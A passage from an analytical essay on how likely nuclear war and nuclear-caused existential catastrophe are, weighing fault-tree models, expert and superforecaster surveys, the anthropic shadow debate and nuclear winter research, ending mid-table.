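Barrett and colleagues studied a different route to nuclear war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a disaster to happen, and assigned each event a range of probabilities. They then drew values from those ranges 10,000 times and calculated the annual hazard for each draw.

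The model follows the American procedure for handling warnings. From 1977 to 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to check possible missile launches. Each year, either none or two of these alarms led to the more serious threat assessment conference. No alarm is known to have reached the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president. The model uses a lower standard of proof in a crisis, so an alarm from one type of sensor could be enough.

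| Assumption | Median hazard a year | Mean hazard a year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 0.02 to 7 percent |
| Leaders would believe one only during a crisis | 0.3 percent | 1 percent | 0.001 to 5 percent |

The means are much higher than the medians because a small share of the draws produced very large hazards. The intervals are wide because the last two steps, convincing a leader and the leader's decision to launch, have almost no history. For events that have never happened, the researchers used a uniform prior, which gives an average probability of 1 in (*n* + 2) after *n* safe outcomes. They knew of only one case in which a leader had considered an immediate launch, Boris Yeltsin's in 1995. Since he held back, *n* is 1, and the rule gives a one in three chance that the next leader to consider an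 immediate launch would order it.

Halving the number of false alarms in the model does not halve the risk. With fewer alarms, officers have dismissed fewer of them, so the estimated chance that they will pass the next one up to a leader rises.

Barrett and colleagues say readers should give more weight to the ranges than to particular values. They think some of their inputs are too high, including the rate of crises, which comes from Hellman and mostly reflects the Cold War. The model also treats Soviet and American procedures as equivalent. If Pavel Podvig is right that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, the model overstates the Soviet part of the danger. But it also leaves out many ways a war could start. Its median is close to Hellman's 1 percent, but it does not independently confirm his estimate, because the two share an input and cover different events.

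Carl Lundgren (2013) combined the chances of nuclear war starting from a crisis, from an accident or false alarm, and from a conventional war that turns nuclear. He used Bayes's theorem to estimate that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years was more than 50 percent. That corresponds to a constant risk of slightly more than 1 percent a year.

### Checking guesses about near misses against survival

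Estimates of the chance that individual incidents would lead to nuclear war can each seem reasonable but be too high together. Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord on her podcast in December 2021 that she would have given many of the near misses about a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. But there were so many that the absence of a war began to look surprising, which made her doubt her ability to judge such cases. Ord agreed that very large totals suggest something has gone wrong. He thought it was extremely hard to assign probabilities to past events once the outcome is known, and that people had written very little about how to do it.

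If there were ten such incidents and they were independent, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. Someone who initially thought a 25 percent risk per incident and a 2.5 percent risk equally likely should, after ten safe outcomes, be about 93 percent confident in the lower figure. This calculation treats survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute.

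A single safe outcome is much weaker evidence. After one incident, the same person should favor the lower figure by only about 57 to 43, so survival should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk on the worst day of 1962.

Of the best-known incidents, only the one involving the submarine B-59 clearly came close to nuclear war under the test applied earlier. Hellman thinks it would not be unreasonable to put the chance of B-59 firing its nuclear torpedo at about 25 percent, because one of the two officers in the reports he relies on wanted to fire. Spread over 77 years, that comes to about 0.3 percent a year for any nuclear use, and less for full-scale war.

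By the same calculation, Kennedy's odds of war over the whole missile crisis, between one in three and even, average 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year, if the war he feared would have been nuclear. Bundy's figure averages about 0.01 percent. Much of the disagreement about the average hazard since 1949 is therefore about how likely war was during those two weeks in October 1962.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

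Scouras writes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war are largely intuitive and range from zero to certainty. Surveys can at least show where informed opinion is concentrated.

Rodriguez combined historical rates, expert surveys and forecasts to estimate the annual chance of nuclear war at 1.1 percent for any war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. She called these figures "deceptively precise". They average answers to different questions, which range from the chance of a single attack that kills one person to the chance of a war that kills a billion.

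One of her sources was the Lugar Survey of 2005, in which the median expert estimated a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues point out that 79 percent of respondents expected terrorists to carry out any such attack. Terrorist attacks are not nuclear war as defined here, and excluding that share leaves about 0.5 percent a year. No attack occurred in those ten years, but that is weak evidence against a forecast that put the chance of no attack at 80 percent.

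Another source was a set of 2018 predictions by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. They put the chance of a fatal nuclear attack by a state before 2021 at 1 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year. They gave such an attack, if it happened, only a 3 percent chance of killing anyone in Russia.

The largest survey of nuclear experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent for the experts, 1 percent for the superforecasters and 10 percent for the public. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. Those who gave low answers stressed the long success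 of deterrence and leaders' caution, while those who gave high ones pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the weakening of arms control.

The survey also asked about smaller events before 2030. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance of a deliberate nuclear attack and 1.3 percent of an inadvertent one, in which a state wrongly believes it is under attack. The superforecasters gave 0.5 and 0.1 percent. Adding the two probabilities and averaging over the period gives roughly 0.4 percent a year for the experts and 0.1 percent for the superforecasters, though medians do not strictly add.

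These answers do not fit together well. The median expert would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 from 5 percent to about 20 percent on learning that a deliberate attack would happen before 2030. But if nuclear use has a 0.4 percent chance each year, the chance of any use by 2045 is about 8 percent. If use led to catastrophe a fifth of the time, the chance of catastrophe would be less than 2 percent, not 5. The experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030, or they may have answered each question separately. The researchers discarded at least one answer from a third of the experts and superforecasters because it contradicted their other answers or written reasons.

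In an earlier tournament, held by the same institute in 2022, participants estimated the chance of a war that would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 8 percent among 12 experts and 4 percent among 88 superforecasters, or about 0.11 and 0.05 percent a year.

There is little newer survey evidence. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which announced a seminar Harvard Kennedy School held in October 2025, repeats the medians from the 2024 survey. Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year* reports a much higher estimate, which Gross called crude. He gave an expected time of about 35 years, but at 2 percent a year the average wait would be 50 years, and 35 years is roughly when the chance of war reaches one half. If the risk had been 2 percent a year since 1949, the world would have had a 21 percent chance of avoiding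 nuclear war until now.

The last column in this table assumes that each hazard stays constant.

| Estimate | Event | Annual hazard | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackman, on Hellman's chain | Nuclear use after a Cuban crisis | 0.2 to 1 percent | 18 to 63 percent |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1 percent | 67 percent |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | American or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9 percent | 60 percent |
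| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.38 percent | 32 percent |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02 to 0.5 percent | 2 to 39 percent |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war | 0.3 to 3 percent | 26 to 95 percent |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25 percent | 22 percent |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05 percent | 5 percent |

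All these annual figures are compatible with 77 years of peace, so the record cannot show which is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled soon enough to score, and nobody has a track record with events this rare. The models are weak because they depend most on steps that have never happened. A range of 0.1 to 1 percent a year for any nuclear war covers most of the estimates and is consistent with both the long peace and at least one very dangerous crisis. For a war that kills tens of millions, 0.05 to 0.5 percent a year is more plausible than Hellman's later range, because a first use might well stop short of full-scale war. Both ranges are judgments, and the top of either implies a large risk over a century.

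### Whether the hazard is constant

The calculations so far mostly assume the risk is the same every year, which fits the data on wars in general surprisingly well. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset could not distinguish their timing from a process in which a new war is equally likely to start every year, or their sizes from random draws from a single distribution in which most wars are small and a few are enormous.

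He then tested whether the period after 1940 was unusually peaceful. It had five large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths), or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. When he simulated history with unchanging odds of war, 62 percent of the runs contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. The postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years before statisticians could say with the usual confidence that the odds had changed. If they haven't, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent each century.

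This weakens any argument that a long peace must have a cause. But Clauset's test rules out only a dramatic shift, because large wars are so rare that even a halving of their frequency could take generations to detect. He also counted wars of every kind, including those in Korea and Vietnam. Deterrence theorists make the narrower claim that nuclear-armed states avoid major wars with each other, which could be true even if the worldwide rate of large wars has not changed.

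The risk of nuclear war has clearly not been constant. Hellman thinks that the worst month of 1962 probably held more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955, in 0.13 percent of the time. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. In October 2022 he compared the danger before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during it to playing once a year. With a six-chambered gun, that is a rise from about 1 percent a year to 17 percent. Even at 17 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for three years would be 58 percent, so the absence of one since then does not refute his estimate.

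Forecasters also thought the danger had risen that autumn, though they disagreed about how much. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects some of their estimates. In October 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, but only a 1.6 percent chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine. In November, the company Good Judgment put the chance of a Russian detonation in Ukraine at 5 percent. The professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gave a 0.35 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. The estimates for a detonation in Ukraine were many times higher than those for a wider war.

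The hazard also depends on decisions. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a description of the advice Kennedy received in 1962. The hawks recommended whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves put avoiding nuclear catastrophe first. The hazard would have been different under a president who sided with the hawks. Participants in the 2024 survey expected the hazard to depend on future events too. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would about double it and an Iranian bomb would raise it by half.

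If the hazard varies, the 3.9 percent bound applies approximately to its average over the 77 years and is a poor guide to the hazard in any particular year. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 30 percent in 1962 and 0.1 percent in every other year. The world would have had a 65 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, and the average hazard would have been about 0.5 percent, although the hazard in no year was close to that average.

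A forecast for the next century depends mainly on how many severe crises occur. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.05 percent in an ordinary year, the chance over 100 years with no crisis like the one in 1962 would be about 5 percent. Two such crises, each with a 15 percent chance of causing nuclear war, would raise the total to about 31 percent.

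## Whether survival itself distorts the record

The estimates so far treat the years without nuclear war as ordinary evidence, like a run of tails from a coin. But a severe enough war would have left nobody to look back on it, so any later observer would find that no such war had happened, however dangerous the period had been. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect. If it applies to nuclear war, the years without one are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

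### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records systematically understate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented observers from existing. They used "anthropic shadow" to mean the events that nobody could find in their own past.

The main example is a supervolcano. Suppose a huge eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have no eruption. Of the 500 that had one, about 50 would still have people. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. People who relied on such records would put the chance at 9 percent instead of 50, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

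Estimating a disaster's frequency from history produces a larger error the deadlier the disaster is. If a certain kind of eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however often they occurred. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust historical estimates of how often events that would certainly wipe out humanity occur. They therefore rejected a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays.

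They focused mainly on natural hazards but listed nuclear war among the possible threats to humanity's survival. Others have extended the argument to the Cold War. The online essay *We live in the luckiest timeline* argues that survival gives "basically zero insight" into such risks, because the world would look the same whether humanity had beaten odds of one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

### Why survival is evidence too

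The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about the planets but not the conclusion. The arithmetic is a calculation of what survivors will see, given a known eruption rate. Survivors don't know the rate and have to infer it from what they see, and their evidence includes the fact that they survived.

In Thomas's version of the supervolcano model, one person lives in each generation. Before each generation there is the same unknown chance of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who lives many generations in, counts the past eruptions to estimate how likely they are.

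Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. He compares an eruption rate of 1 in 2 per generation with 1 in 11.

- Life is about 280 times as likely to last 11 generations if the rate is 1 in 11.
- Given that life has lasted, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2.
- Together, the two facts favor the rate of 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

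One head in 11 tosses would favor a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same 72 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues found a real bias, but the evidence from survival exactly offsets it, so Jack can use the frequency he observes. Thomas thinks they overlooked how strongly survival is evidence for a low rate.

To show why the two effects cancel, Thomas imagines a man who tosses a coin repeatedly while his dog watches. The dog has a known chance of barking each time it sees heads, and it stays silent throughout. Its silence suggests few heads, but the man has already counted them, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Likewise, once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about their rate from knowing that none was fatal.

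The dog's bark would not have killed anyone, however, so Thomas adds Jill, who studies the Earth's history from the safety of Mars. She could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth, so nobody would accuse her of selection bias for using the observed frequency of eruptions. Jack knows as much about the eruptions as Jill does. He could not have discovered a fatal one, but Thomas argues that people should reason from the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

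The disagreement can change published estimates. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) estimates the rate of cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth, using the planet's late formation as evidence instead of its survival. According to Thomas, this method shows with 95 percent confidence that such disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Counting survival as evidence in the same model raises that minimum to 4.5 billion years.

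### What the reply assumes about observers

Thomas's argument depends on two assumptions about how people should reason from their own existence. One is that Jill should match her expectations to the known chances even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. Some philosophers start instead from a person who does not yet know who she is. Learning that she is Jill would then be evidence for histories with fewer people, in which life on Earth ended early, because each person is a larger share of a small population. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about a coin toss would then depend on whether the toss affects how many people live in the future.

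The other assumption is that, given everything they both know, being Jack and being Jill are equally likely whatever the eruption rate. If so, Jack learns nothing about the rate from being Jack. Someone who rejects this assumption could still claim that the record misleads only Jack, but would have to explain why.

The online essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies two standard rules for reasoning from one's own existence to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if chance had first picked a possible world and then a random observer in it. Under the self-indication assumption, worlds with more observers are also more likely to be picked. The essay compares a Cold War with a 99 percent chance of causing extinction to one with a 10 percent chance. For someone alive afterward, both rules favor the safer one by 90 to 1. They agree because all the surviving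 worlds in the example have the same population.

According to *Against anthropic shadow*, the shadow does appear if there are many inhabited planets and people treat themselves as random draws only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Everyone in that group has survived that long, so survival cannot distinguish a safe planet from a dangerous one. The essay calls this choice of group arbitrary. If the group also includes people who lived earlier, survival counts as evidence again.

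The same essay describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. His survival is evidence that he picked the safer gun, so he has reason to keep it for the next round. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 0.1 percent chance.

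### The dispute applied to 77 years of peace

If the annual hazard of nuclear war were 0.1 percent, about 9,259 of 10,000 imagined 77-year histories would stay peaceful, compared with about 958 if it were 3 percent. Ordinary updating on 77 peaceful years therefore favors the lower hazard by about 9.7 to 1.

Suppose that a war would have left no one alive to observe the record, and that people should take their own existence for granted before they consider the evidence. Everyone alive today would then see peace whether the risk of war had been high or low, so the peace would not be evidence for either.

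If a war would have removed only half the observers, some people would be alive today in the histories with a war. At the lower hazard, 96 percent of all the people alive today would live in peaceful histories, compared with 17.5 percent at the higher one. Peace would then favor the lower hazard by about 5.5 to 1. (The match with the factor of 5.5 in the supervolcano example is a coincidence.)

| Share of today's observers a war would have removed | How strongly peace favors 0.1 percent over 3 percent |
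|---|---|
| None | 9.7 to 1 |
| A quarter | 7.6 to 1 |
| Half | 5.5 to 1 |
| Nine tenths | 1.9 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 |

On Thomas's view, the answer is 9.7 to 1 in every row. On the other view, it depends on how many people a war would kill, which is disputed, and on who counts as an observer. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, guessed that after a war that killed a billion people, a tenth as many people as before would be interested in questions like this one. If only those people count as observers, such a war belongs in the row for nine tenths, even though most of humanity would survive it. But an estimate of nuclear risk should not depend on how many people are interested in such questions.

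Another commenter argued that the peace is less informative to someone whose family ran a shop in Washington than to someone in New Zealand, because a war would probably have killed the shopkeepers. Much like Jack and Jill, these two people could share everything they knew about the Cold War and still disagree about the chance of war next year, simply because one is from Washington. That disagreement is hard to defend, which is a good reason to prefer Thomas's answer.

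Some writers still use simulations to defend the idea of an anthropic shadow. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* simulated 100,000 worlds in which disasters killed anywhere from 2 to 100 percent of the population. For disasters short of extinction, the bias was surprisingly small. When severe disasters could also do lasting damage to a world's growth, the average observer estimated the chance of the worst ones at about half its true value. But the simulation, like the example of the 1,000 planets, fixes the true rates and then records what observers see, so it does not show what an observer who is unsure of the rates should conclude.

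Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, thinks people disagree about what survival proves because they differ in how sure they are of their first estimate of the risk. Someone who begins with a broad range of possible hazards averaging 1 percent a year should lower the average to about 0.64 percent after 62 peaceful years, while someone almost certain that the hazard is 1 percent should lower it only to 0.99 percent. These adjustments would be the same if the event could not kill anyone. People who say that survival proves nothing may therefore just be very confident that the world is dangerous.

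### The missing small wars

Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow cannot use it to dismiss the whole record, because many possible nuclear attacks would have left almost everyone alive. People survived to record the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Billions would also have survived a strike on one more city, or a nuclear war in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had few bombs. Neither has happened since 1945. The accidental explosion that nearly happened at Goldsboro would also have left many witnesses.

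If nuclear war had been likely all along and selection had hidden the danger, most observers would probably have a limited nuclear war in their past. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* credits a similar point to Michael Vassar, who noted that people would probably rebuild after a nuclear war, so the anthropic shadow argument predicts traces of past nuclear mass deaths. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* asks why people can remember two world wars if selection hides disasters that set civilization back.

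The strength of this argument depends on how many nuclear wars would have stayed limited. Suppose half would have, and the other half would have left no observers. Even if this selection effect hides every war in the second group, the absence of limited wars favors an annual hazard of 0.1 percent over 3 percent by about 3 to 1. The ratio rises to nearly 8 to 1 if nine tenths would have stayed limited, and falls to about 1.3 to 1 if only a tenth would have.

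So the argument has little force for someone who thinks almost any use of a nuclear weapon would have escalated until it killed everyone. That view is extreme, particularly for the years when arsenals were small and for wars between minor nuclear powers. Anyone who thinks many nuclear wars would stay limited can treat the long peace as evidence of a lower hazard, whichever theory of observers is correct.

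### Biases that need no theory of observers

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that selection problems can arise with any kind of sample, not just with observers. The record of near misses has several ordinary selection problems. They hardly affect the count of years without a nuclear attack, since no government could hide the destruction of a city, but they do affect any estimate that relies on alarms and accidents.

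Governments keep their mistakes secret, so the known incidents are only some of those that happened. Scouras notes that documents released over the years show that the most likely paths to nuclear use in the Cold War were quite different from the deliberate, large-scale attack that preoccupied leaders at the time. Secrecy can also make an incident look worse than it was. Petrov's alarm, for example, looked worse before Pavel Podvig described the Soviet chain of command.

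Writers tend to repeat the most dramatic version of an incident, such as the disputed vote aboard B-59. These versions then become evidence in arguments about risk. The essay that reports the simulations, for example, says that one person's courage probably averted nuclear war. Several books that repeat one witness's story are still only one piece of evidence.

**The choice of incidents.** *We live in the luckiest timeline* relies on Wikipedia's list of 42 nuclear close calls. Neither that list nor the dataset of Baum and colleagues, which their institute describes as perhaps the largest of its kind, is a random sample. People compile such lists by looking for events that seemed dangerous, and they leave out most of the routine warnings that officers dismissed. The lists can therefore show how warning systems fail, but not what share of all warnings nearly ended in war. The number of entries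 is also a poor measure of danger, because it partly reflects how widely the compiler searched and which countries opened their files.

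## Whether a nuclear war would have been an existential catastrophe

The estimates drawn from the long peace, with or without these corrections, are of the chance of nuclear war. The chance of an existential catastrophe is much smaller, because a war would have to kill everyone or leave survivors who never rebuilt civilization. Explosions alone could not do that. They would have to start fires large enough to send soot into the stratosphere, and the soot would have to dim the sun long enough to ruin several years of harvests and spread famine far beyond the fighting.

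### Earlier fears of extinction

Scouras lists several ways people once expected nuclear weapons to end humanity. In 1942 physicists working on the bomb wondered whether an explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s the public feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957). Researchers later found that fallout would not spread as far or last as long as people had feared.

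Concern then turned to the ozone layer. Explosions and smoke would deplete it, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer on that scale would fall far short of causing human extinction, though the ultraviolet light would also harm crops and ocean life.

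The remaining fear is nuclear winter, a severe cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. The idea reached the public in 1983. Scouras thinks few scientists regard it as an extinction threat, though it could kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout together.

### From burning cities to famine

A firestorm is a fire so intense that it draws in the surrounding air, which keeps it burning. The one at Hiroshima released roughly ten times as much energy as the bomb. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which lifts it higher.

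Scientists saw this happen after forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, which sent up between 6,000 and 20,000 metric tons of soot. The smallest nuclear war that modelers usually study would send up 5 million tons, at least 250 times as much. The forest fires are therefore evidence for the mechanism, but they provide little evidence of how much soot a burning city would send up.

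In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would go hungry after wars of different sizes. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

| Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere (million tons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
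|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest simulated war, the world's farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield about 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C and crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories in the third and fourth years.

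The famine figures depend heavily on how people respond. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give people half of the grain that now feeds livestock. Under those assumptions, the cooling from the 500-weapon war could starve 2.5 billion people. If countries instead shared all food equally, wasted none and gave people all of the livestock grain, everyone could in principle survive even that war. The model leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed, which would save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would cause more deaths.

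Even in the largest war, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would still have food after two years. Australia would do better than most countries because its wheat would hold up. Some scientists expect worse. The announcement of a lecture by atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), suggests that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, approaching the population of the planet, though it calls these deaths difficult to predict.

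### How much soot would rise

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the 100-weapon war starting with the fires themselves. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* reports that the fires made about 3.7 million tons of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometers, so the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the researchers instead placed 5 million tons directly in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, they got cooling similar to what earlier studies had found. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about how soot at high altitude affects the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack.

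A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found that the climate effect depends on how much fuel there is to burn. In the simulations in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, fires that consume 10 kilograms of fuel per square meter do not affect average global climate. At 160 kilograms per square meter, 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past send soot into the stratosphere and cool the surface. The effect lasts about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

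The Los Alamos team also assumed dry air, but water vapor releases heat as it condenses, which pushes smoke higher. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, later calculated that a dry plume in the tropics would have to be at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air about a kilometer up to reach the stratosphere. In their simulations, dry firestorms produced at most half that temperature difference, while moist ones reached the stratosphere. This weakens the Los Alamos result, although rain can also wash soot out of the air.

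Both laboratories studied 100 small weapons, so their results do not show that thousands of larger ones would be equally harmless to the climate.

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, since nuclear winter would make an American first strike self-destructive. Some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, instead suspected that the research exaggerated the danger, because much of it seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. These possible motives are reasons to check the work, but they aren't evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

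The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, did no modeling of its own and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and what they emit, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and nobody knows how well firefighters could work after an attack. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

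### The arsenals of the 1980s and of 2026

The world now has less than a fifth as many nuclear weapons as in 1986. The National Academies note that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which today's stockpiles could not supply. The Academies' largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and they think a country at war would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. The Rutgers team's largest war uses 4,400 weapons, more than all nine nuclear-armed states together had deployed in January 2026. The team's estimate of 5 billion deaths is therefore for a war near the upper end of what is possible today.

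When arsenals shrink, the harm a war could do falls by a smaller proportion than the number of weapons. In the Rutgers table, the largest war uses almost nine times as many weapons as the next largest but produces about three times as much soot and leaves about twice as many people without food. The wars take place in different locations, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern is plausible because the first few hundred weapons could burn many of the most crowded targets. Ross cites research finding that a war between the United States and Russia with their reduced arsenals could still cool the world as much as the last ice age did. A war fought with 2,000 warheads could cause much less cooling if many of them hit missile silos and bases away from cities.

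Dependence on trade could also spread the damage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that today's food, water, energy and financial systems are so tightly linked that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from any explosion.

A nuclear war in the mid-1980s would therefore probably have been more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than one today, but perhaps not by much. A war in 1949, when arsenals were still small, would almost certainly not have caused one.

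### Whether the survivors would recover

Scouras sees "no credible scenario" in which too few people would be left to repopulate the planet, though he acknowledges that a war could set civilization back centuries. Tournament forecasters who gave low odds of extinction similarly argued that a war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or Arctic tundra that nobody would target.

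These are good arguments against extinction, but a permanent collapse would also be an existential catastrophe. A billion survivors would be about as many people as were alive in the early nineteenth century, and they would have libraries, tools and scrap metal that people then did not. They would also face a decade of cold, ruined industries and possibly further wars over food. The evidence about recovery is the thinnest, since no global industrial society has ever collapsed. The National Academies' review covers only the first weeks to decades after a war. Recovery seems much more likely than not, but Scouras is too confident if he means to rule out permanent collapse too.

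### Estimates of the existential risk

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute compares his figure with several others. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported a 1 percent chance of extinction from nuclear wars before 2100, and Michael Aird extrapolated a 1.58 percent chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear risk by 2100. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a 0.005 percent chance of what they called infinite impact by 2115. The highest of these figures is more than 300 times the lowest, though they cover slightly different outcomes and periods.

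Participants in the tournament gave separate probabilities for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction if there is a catastrophe |
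|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4 percent | 0.074 percent | 2 percent |
| Nuclear experts | 8 percent | 0.55 percent | 7 percent |
| General existential-risk experts | 7.24 percent | 0.7 percent | 10 percent |
| Public | 10 percent | 2 percent | 20 percent |

The nuclear experts' estimate for catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction is more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. These ratios are unreliable, however, because the superforecasters' answers for 2030 imply that only 0.2 percent of catastrophes would lead to extinction, a tenth of the figure for 2100. They may have expected later wars to be deadlier or had trouble with such small probabilities. All of these extinction forecasts exclude permanent collapse with more than 5,000 survivors,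 so they are not directly comparable with Ord's.

### From the chance of war to the chance of existential catastrophe

Three illustrative values reproduce Ord's figure, though he may have reached it differently. Suppose the chance of nuclear war in a century is 40 percent, which corresponds to an annual hazard of about 0.5 percent, within the range that the record and the forecasts support. Suppose also that a quarter of nuclear wars would be full-scale, and that 1 percent of full-scale wars would be existential:

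0.40 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Changing one factor at a time shows which matters most. The range for the first factor comes from annual hazards of 0.1 to 1 percent. The range for the second reconciles Martin Hellman's estimates for nuclear use and for full-scale war. The range for the third is what Pamlin and Armstrong's figure and Aird's would imply if both were based on a 10 percent chance of full-scale war.

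| Factor | Value used | Range | Existential risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war occurs | 40 percent | 10 to 63 percent | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 630 |
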